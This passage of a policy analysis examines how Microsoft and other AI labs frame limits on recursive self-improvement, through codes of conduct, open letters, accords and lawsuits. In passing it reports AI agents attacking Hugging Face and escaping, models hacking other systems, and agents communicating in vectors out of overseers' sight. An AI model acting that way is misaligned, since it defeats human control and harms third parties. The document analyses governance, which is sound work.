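The risks add up in the same way. If each model had a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the approvers missed and that ended their control, the chance of at least one such flaw in 26 models would be about 23% (1 − 0.99²⁶). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Suleyman's own point that people would have to contain a self-improving system "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". By that reasoning, he should be wary of approved research. He hasn't said publicly whether Microsoft would do it.

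The refusal clearly covers a closed loop with no set limits, in which AI trains one successor after another without anyone's approval. But a loop can be bounded without a person approving each model. Suppose a lab runs a closed loop for one weekend, on a fixed number of chips, to improve a model that only reads X-rays. Nobody approves the versions in between, but Suleyman could reasonably call the loop bounded because its time, computing power and purpose are limited. The lab could then extend the weekend to a month and the X-rays to all of medicine, and it would be hard to identify the day the loop became unbounded.

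Microsoft's refusal is narrower than it sounds. The only system it clearly rules out is a general one that improves without end and without human approval. Few of Microsoft's rivals openly defend such a system. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised", and Kavukcuoglu says Google won't completely abandon supervision. Microsoft stated its objection before either of them, but its commitment may not be very different from their positions.

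Suleyman was more specific in an interview for Albergotti (2025), *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. He argued that people must be able to control AI models in language they understand. Models work internally with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and agents that exchanged vectors directly might cooperate faster than agents that write to each other in English. A developer that banned such exchanges would give up some speed, but it could check its own compliance. Such a ban is a better candidate for a limit than the word "unbounded", especially now that OpenAI finds its models' written reasoning less dependable. But Suleyman described understandable language as a need and did not promise that Microsoft would never build agents that communicate in vectors.

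### Later statements

In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might run away from people. In effect, he promised to withhold superintelligence until people can control it. This is stronger than the essay because it commits the company to stopping. How often it would have to stop depends on how "might" is interpreted. Nobody can prove that a very capable model will stay under control, so a strict reading could require Microsoft to stop at the first serious doubt. A looser reading would let it continue until it saw clear signs of danger, which might come late.

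His warnings became more vivid during 2026, and he kept predicting rapid progress. In February he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most computer-based desk work within 12 to 18 months. By September he was warning that AI could create a "silicon species" to rival humans (Euronews, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*, 2026). Successionists hope for something close to this, but he meant it as a danger. In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, objected that Microsoft had not slowed down and was racing to the frontier while putting AI agents on people's Windows computers.

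The objection is partly fair, because someone can think a technology is dangerous and still believe that a careful company should develop it, as Pachocki and Amodei do. An agent that rearranges a user's files is also very different from one that trains its successor. But Suleyman had said a year earlier that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, so he was describing the danger of something his own company had chosen to do.

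*No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a slightly more cautious forecast that Suleyman gave on 7 December 2026. He now expects models to exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. He also said training runs with 1,000 times today's computation are already "baked into the system". AI research is mostly digital knowledge work, so if he is right, AI could do much of it by about the time OpenAI wants its automated researcher. Microsoft would then have to decide which of the three designs it accepts.

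In the same interview he argued that AI can't suffer because it has no biological pain network, and so doesn't deserve the moral protection that people and animals get. He criticised Anthropic for speculating about Claude's welfare, and said that a model which first asks how it feels would make control "much, much more difficult". When the interviewer cited research that found patterns inside models which work somewhat like pain, Suleyman replied that nothing in biology corresponds to them. Many philosophers would dispute that consciousness needs biology, but his case for control doesn't depend on that claim. His view makes the decision to switch off a dangerous system look easier, but people may need to be able to do so even if the system can suffer, just as they may have to restrain a dangerous person.

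### The draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for how its models should behave. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) gives its length as 37 pages. In the draft, Microsoft predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within the next decade, and calls containing and aligning them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026).

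The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Suppose an agent has to compare two training runs, but its access to one of them has expired. Under the draft, it should stop and report that it could not finish, even if it could get in with a colleague's password.

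The models must also accept correction, modification and complete shutdown by authorised people. This matters because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal afterwards. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists several related rules. Models may not expand their goals beyond what an operator asked for, hide what they are doing or obscure their communications. If a model delegates work to other agents, those agents must follow rules at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. Users and operators also can't override certain red lines, such as a ban on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

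In practice, "human control" here means control by Microsoft and its business customers. The code takes precedence over users' wishes, and only authorised people can order a shutdown. Someone has to hold that authority, and a model that obeyed everyone would be less safe, but Microsoft and its customers are a small part of the humanity that Suleyman's essay promises to serve.

Gibson lists no rule that forbids a model from helping to improve AI. The closest is a ban on deceptive, collusive or "self-reinforcing mechanisms" that evade human oversight. This would cover a model that secretly arranged its own training, but not obviously a closed loop that Microsoft had set up on purpose. If an authorised manager told a model to train its successor, and that successor to train the next, each would be following its operator's instructions without expanding its goals or evading oversight. The code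 would apply to every model in the chain, so each should still stop when told, but there might be very little time to tell it.

The draft was not yet part of training when Microsoft published it. The company opened a six-week consultation, which was due to end in late October, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, the code describes how Microsoft would like its models to behave. Microsoft's current models may already follow many of the rules, since most developers train their models to refuse to help with weapons, but the draft isn't evidence that they do.

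### Rules for models and rules for the company

The draft code consists mainly of rules for the model, but the decision to build a closed loop belongs to the company's managers. A rule that a model must stop when told to doesn't oblige anyone to tell it. Similarly, a bus company that teaches its drivers to brake at red lights would still need a separate rule to prevent managers from sending them out on twelve-hour shifts.

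Microsoft can implement a rule about a model's behaviour only by training the model to follow it, and training is unreliable, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A rule for Microsoft's own staff, such as a requirement that three people approve each new model before it does any research, would hold even if the model had learned the wrong values. A company serious about bounded self-improvement would want both kinds of rule.

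Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a revised Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal requirements for building and using AI. Two new chapters separate the duties of AI developers from those of deployers, and riskier uses need extra safeguards. This is ordinary and useful governance, but it seems aimed more at products than at AI that designs AI.

Microsoft's nearest thing to a written limit on automated AI research is its Frontier Governance Framework, which dates from February 2025, nine months before the humanist essay. The framework tracks whether a model can do expert-level work by itself, including AI research, and commits Microsoft to pausing development and deployment if the company finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. This resembles OpenAI's promise to stop work on systems it can't safeguard, and has the same weakness, since the company itself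 decides which mitigations are sufficient.

### Microsoft's own models

Until autumn 2025, Microsoft had little opportunity to build a dangerous model of its own. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence and capped the computing power it could use to train a model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn. He announced the humanist approach days after a new contract removed the restrictions.

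Suleyman has made up a lot of ground since then. Microsoft AI now offers MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model for which it claims top results "at a mid-weight price" on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software. Its smaller coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, works inside GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. These are the company's own descriptions, and a model that does well for its price may still trail the best models. Suleyman puts Microsoft two or three months behind the "absolute frontier", which is close enough for its decisions about self-improvement to matter.

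The public knows much less about how Microsoft AI uses these models to build the next ones. Its staff presumably write code with Copilot or something like it, and Suleyman's remark to Axios implies more than that. But Microsoft AI doesn't seem to have published anything like OpenAI's agent-workdays or Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research. Microsoft AI has objected to unbounded self-improvement more explicitly than the other companies, but it has told the public the least about how much self-improvement it does. It could easily correct this by stating which of the three designs its research now resembles.

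### A quarter of OpenAI

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft held roughly 27% of it. At that share, every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value adds about $27 billion to the value of Microsoft's stake. Later fundraising may have diluted the stake, but it would still be large. If OpenAI builds its automated AI researcher by March 2028 and investors are pleased, Microsoft will be among those who gain the most.

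Microsoft also gets OpenAI's technology. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had sought to extend the partnership to 2030 to keep early access to OpenAI's best models. He called the result "a best-of-both environment", in which Microsoft could pursue its own superintelligence and work closely with OpenAI. This leaves a large gap in Microsoft's refusal. If OpenAI used unbounded self-improvement to produce a much better model, Microsoft could sell that model without having built anything unbounded itself.

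The draft code leaves the same gap. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), which opened the consultation, presents it as a code for "MAI Models". Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that it doesn't bind other developers' models that Microsoft hosts. Two customers who rent AI from Microsoft could therefore get models with quite different rules about shutdown.

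It would be unfair to hold Microsoft responsible for everything OpenAI does, since it owns a minority of the company and a nonprofit governs it. Selling the shares would only pass them to someone who might care less about control, and a large shareholder and supplier can press for caution in private. But Microsoft refuses to pursue unbounded self-improvement because of its dangers, so it should explain why it keeps a large stake in a company that may pursue it. Microsoft could also say publicly that it would not host or sell a model that came out of an unapproved closed loop. It would give up more under that rule than under anything in Suleyman's essay, and the rule would apply to the companies most likely to build such a loop.

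The stake also makes it harder to take Microsoft's view of the race at face value. Suleyman rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". But on the day the essay appeared, Fortune reported that he agreed with David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, that America should accelerate because "it's critical for the West in general". He also wanted a team culture focused on the absolute frontier. He may mean only that winning isn't the purpose of competing. Microsoft is still well placed in the race, with its own team near the front and a large share in one of the leaders.

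### Whether the refusal has cost anything

Suleyman told Albergotti that Microsoft would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. He called this a tough trade-off and said that accelerating no matter what would be "a crazy suicide mission". Thirteen months later, the only sacrifice he has publicly named is Microsoft's lag behind the frontier. According to Lichtenberg, Suleyman said in December that the company was two or three months behind "deliberately", because "the cost of being at the absolute frontier is very high".

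He had just called safety and containment "the only thing that matters", so by "cost" he may have meant the danger of working at the frontier, but money is the more natural reading. A lab that follows a few months behind the leaders can save a lot of money by learning from their mistakes. This may also be safer, since Microsoft can see what goes wrong with a new kind of model before it builds one. But if Microsoft is holding back to save money, it will stop holding back when the frontier gets cheaper.

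There is also some doubt about whether Microsoft is going slowly "deliberately". In November 2025 Suleyman told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before his team produced frontier models. Being two or three months behind after thirteen months is roughly what he predicted, or slightly better. A company that started late and is catching up on schedule can't easily show that it is also choosing to go slowly. Microsoft would have a clearer case if it caught up with its rivals and then chose not to pass them.

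The refusal itself has probably not deprived Microsoft of anything so far, because other labs don't seem able to build a working closed loop yet. Google DeepMind says it is still far from a complete loop, and Anthropic rates none of its research as fully automated.

### The case for an early promise

A limit may be easier to keep if a company states it before there is pressure to abandon it. When a closed loop becomes possible, the first company to reach it will be under pressure from investors, rivals and its own excited researchers to continue. That will be a bad time to start thinking about principles, and Microsoft can do so now. It can hire people who share the principle and may object or leave if the company changes its mind, and it can avoid research that is only useful if the loop closes. Critics will also be able to quote Suleyman's words back at him, although a vague word like "unbounded"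 makes those quotes less useful.

Anthropic loosened its early promise to pause training as its models approached the threshold, which is a reason not to rely on Microsoft's limit just because it was stated early. Microsoft may be in a better position to keep its word, because it earns most of its money from software and cloud computing and could accept being second in AI more comfortably than a company that sells little else.

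Keeping AI under control is also good for Microsoft's business. Albergotti argues that Microsoft's customers aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". A bank that wants to automate its paperwork, for example, needs software that follows instructions. Microsoft's refusal is therefore less of a sacrifice, but it is also more believable as a forecast of what the company will do, because companies tend to keep profitable promises. This incentive is weaker for the research behind the product. The bank cares whether the model misfiles its loans, but has little reason to ask whether people approved each of the models that came before it.

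Suleyman has critics on both sides. Goldman and Kahn called superintelligence "better marketing than science" for now, and saw "humanist" as a deliberate way to distinguish Microsoft from OpenAI and Meta. The first complaint is weaker now, given what AI has since done in mathematics, but the second still applies as long as the word excludes so little. The month before the essay, hundreds of prominent people had called for a complete ban on superintelligence, which would include a humanist version. At the other extreme, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its techno-optimist manifesto that slowing AI down causes deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

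That last argument doesn't weaken Microsoft's position much. Its medical work suggests that a company can pursue some of the benefits without a closed loop. MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, and Suleyman says human doctors solve about 20% of them at most. A closed loop might bring better medicine sooner, but anyone who gives that as a reason to build one also has to count the people who would be harmed if it went wrong.

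### The refusal under the five questions

On its firmest reading, the refusal rules out a general AI that improves itself endlessly without human approval. Microsoft could still automate nearly all of its AI research if someone approves each new model, and could perhaps run closed loops with a budget or a narrow purpose. Its promise to stop developing a system that might run away is broader, but Microsoft has not stated what evidence would be enough to make it stop.

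Nobody outside Microsoft decides when either of them applies. Suleyman asks in the essay how certain anyone can be of keeping control, "And who makes that assessment?" That is the right question, but he doesn't answer it. In its consultation on the draft code, Microsoft let the public comment on the rules for models, which is more than most companies offer, but it gave outsiders no vote on the rules and no say over its research.

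Microsoft probably could not yet have built a system that improves itself without limit, so it has given up nothing by refusing to. It has also made no sacrifice in its dealings with OpenAI, where refusing would already be expensive.

Outsiders will be able to partly test the draft code. Once Microsoft trains models on it, researchers can give a model a long task, order it to stop halfway, and see whether it stops. They can't test the refusal this way, because a closed loop would run inside the company and the finished model might look the same as any other. To check it, they would need evaluators inside Microsoft, or at least regular figures on how much of its research AI does and who approves the results.

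Nothing has yet tested Microsoft's refusal. The final version of the code, due to guide development from 2027, will be an early sign of how seriously the company takes it. Microsoft could add a sentence telling its managers that no model may train its successor until named people have examined and approved it, though there is little time to do so if Suleyman's forecast for 2027 and 2028 is right.

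## How the companies answered calls to bind all of them

Anthropic has said it expects to slow down if the other leading labs verifiably do too, and Hassabis would like a slower pace if the labs can coordinate one. In the second half of 2026, three proposals tested whether the companies meant it. Employees asked for the means to slow automated AI research, Amodei asked the leading labs to slow down together, and four nonprofits asked a court to stop five developers. A company that kept going only because its competitors did should have welcomed at least some of these proposals.

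### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signers later reached 1,386.

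The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Some signers run the research in question. They included Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, from OpenAI; Amodei, Kaplan and Clark from Anthropic; Sekhon and Anca Dragan, who leads the company's work on AI safety, from Google; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief AI scientist, from Meta. Microsoft employees signed too, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

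Pachocki and Sekhon could sign the letter and still press ahead without contradicting themselves, because the letter is about being able to slow down later. In a comment on it, Sekhon wrote that people must build the tools "before we need them". Pachocki had announced the 2028 target with Altman, and within about a month of the letter Sekhon told a summit that recursive self-improvement was a key part of the case for investing in AI.

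OpenAI also responded as a company, in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up the development of frontier models so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the necessary tools. The statement supports the letter's specific request but puts the need for a slowdown at an unknown later date. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, which makes the company's position clear enough. For Google, Meta and Microsoft, the signatures are better evidence of what some staff want than of company policy, since signers commented in a personal capacity.

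The letter doesn't seem to have changed how any company did its research. OpenAI's summer pause had begun eight days before it, because of the attack. In September the company said its research intern was finished and kept its date for the automated researcher. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had urged labs in his comment to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. The labs came closest to this in late November and early December, when OpenAI proposed a shared ceiling based on perplexity and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures.

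### Who agreed with Amodei, and to what

Amodei's essay of 12 September was a harder test because he wanted the labs to slow down, not only to prepare to do so. His first step was to embed evaluators in the labs. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

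*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Altman's reply, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk's, which was only "Dario is right." Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, agreed publicly the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

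Altman also promised outside evaluators the same access employees have, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), a Chinese news report. This promise matches Amodei's first step but leaves OpenAI's 2028 target unchanged. Hassabis and Musk don't seem to have promised anything specific when they gave their support, and none of the three seems to have said how fast would be too fast.

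Microsoft was not one of the four labs, and Suleyman doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the call. Two days later Microsoft published its draft code of conduct, which is mainly about how models should behave.

| Company | Support for a slower pace | Support for a specific term | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed it | Admitted embedded evaluators | Postponed a training run and adopted the 14-day wait |
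| OpenAI | Altman agreed | Promised evaluators employee-level access | Paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis agreed | None known | Released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks |
| Microsoft | None known | None known | Published a draft code for its models |

Google DeepMind's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with its endorsement. Kavukcuoglu partly credited self-improvement for the lab's faster releases that autumn. In fairness, the lab may have trained much of Gemini 4 before September, and Hassabis no longer ran the lab. But if Hassabis was speaking for Google, the company had agreed that AI was advancing too fast and then publicly attributed part of its success to one of the main causes of that speed.

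OpenAI stopped some of its training, but an escaped agent is enough to explain that. Only Anthropic, which had put forward the proposal, made changes that clearly followed from it.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the call, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to move more slowly than competition would make them. The subscribers cite the July letter as a sign that the agreement was already taking shape.

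This is a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step, and he had expected it. He wrote in the essay that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs "or at least" enabled them. But the plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Competition law may therefore be a good reason for a lab not to sign a private agreement with its rivals to slow down, but it is a poor reason to withhold support for a legal limit or to avoid saying which kinds of automated research the lab would give up if every lab had to.

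### What the White House Accord covers

The government brought the labs together less than three weeks after Amodei's call, and on 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, but no one from Microsoft.

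The two-page accord has four layers. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

None of the terms that Mascellino describes concerns self-improvement. Suppose a lab lets a model design and train its successor over a weekend, with nobody approving the result. The lab could monitor both models, have staff and an auditor confirm that the monitors work, and report to the board on Monday. It would have followed all four layers while running a closed loop. Good monitoring might well persuade a careful lab to stop, but the accord leaves that choice to the lab. The accord does have a term on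 models that hack other systems, which several signatories had recently had to admit their own models had done.

Four of the six companies had endorsed a slower pace that month. They may have wanted a stronger text and failed to get one because Trump opposes new safety rules and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The most useful part for pacing may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings give them a place to discuss automated research with the president's approval, though a voluntary accord can't protect them from antitrust law.

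### The order that four nonprofits want

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued five developers in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI (the company and its Foundation) and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. The nonprofits did not sue Microsoft.

The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection law that covers unlawful business practices in general. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement first among the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)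 summarises the developers' warnings, including that AI will soon begin to improve itself without human intervention, and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want the judge to ban the development or deployment of systems more capable than the best each company had on the day of the complaint. They also want a ban on using AI to "autonomously conduct or direct" research and development of more capable systems.

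The ban on autonomous research is the closest anyone has come to asking a court for a limit on automated AI research, and its scope would depend on how the court interpreted "autonomously". It would probably apply to Google DeepMind's agents if, as Faisal reports, they choose which experiments to run. OpenAI's intern, which works under human direction, would probably be legal. The automated researcher planned for 2028 might be legal too, since OpenAI describes it as able to work under human supervision. Anthropic would have to argue that the ban doesn't cover the 26% of its research that Claude leads while people only supervise. If a judge decided that research with any human supervision isn't autonomous, the ban would forbid little except full RSI.

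No company has publicly accepted or rejected the second ban, as far as I know. Bot Mutiny reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. It found no ruling and no filed response by the next day, though one day of silence means very little. Amodei came closest to an answer on 30 November, when he rejected a pause in AI development but warned every company against full RSI. He seems to oppose what the first ban would do and to share the concern behind the second.

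An earlier case shows why it is hard to tell whether lawsuits change what labs do. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. But an agent had also just escaped, so the pause may have been unrelated to the filing. The judge had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November.

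### China, verification and regulatory capture

ABC News reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that Trump wants rapid development partly to keep the United States ahead of China. Concern about China counts most against the nonprofits' suit, because it would stop five American developers while Chinese labs carried on, and least against the letter, because its signers asked for an international effort. One signer, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

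Amodei thinks democracies could start first without giving up the American lead. But if American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, the lead shrinks, so the slowdown has to end or spread to China before the lead runs out. Competition with China is therefore a fair objection to a long American slowdown. It has less force against terms that would hardly slow anyone, such as publishing the share of research that AI directs. Google and Microsoft have not published that figure, and competition with China does not explain why.

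Automated research is harder to verify than most things a treaty might cover, because inspectors can't tell from a finished model whether a person or an AI chose the experiments behind it. To check the nonprofits' second ban, someone would have to work inside the lab, pick a sample of experiments, and find out who proposed each one and who could have rejected it. Embedded evaluators could do this, so Altman's promise of access may be more useful than his endorsement of pacing.

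The letter's signers say the world still lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development at every frontier lab. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the government to speed up work on verification and give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. That is about 0.04% of the $205 billion Google is investing. The $84 million wouldn't pay for a worldwide verification system, but the comparison suggests that cost is not the main reason nobody has built one.

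Trump's adviser David Sacks had a different objection to Amodei's November plan for legislation, calling it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. He meant that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is plausible because a large lab can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small one can, and Amodei concedes that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before. He replies that the rules Anthropic supports tend to exempt small companies, but this does not settle whether they would favour Anthropic over its closest rivals.

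A law that suited Anthropic might still be good policy. Regulatory capture can also happen without a law. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House Accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. If that is right, the accord gives the industry more control over its rules than Amodei's plan would, because he wants a government agency with the power to block a model.

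Regulatory capture is an even less likely motive for supporting the nonprofits' ban on autonomous research. The ban would restrict only the companies the nonprofits sued and let everyone else catch up, so it would do little for a lab that wanted rules to hold back its competitors. A lab that fears automated research and worries mainly about its American rivals could accept the ban while fighting the freeze on new models. But accepting it would be legally risky, because it might look like an admission that the lab's current research was unlawful.
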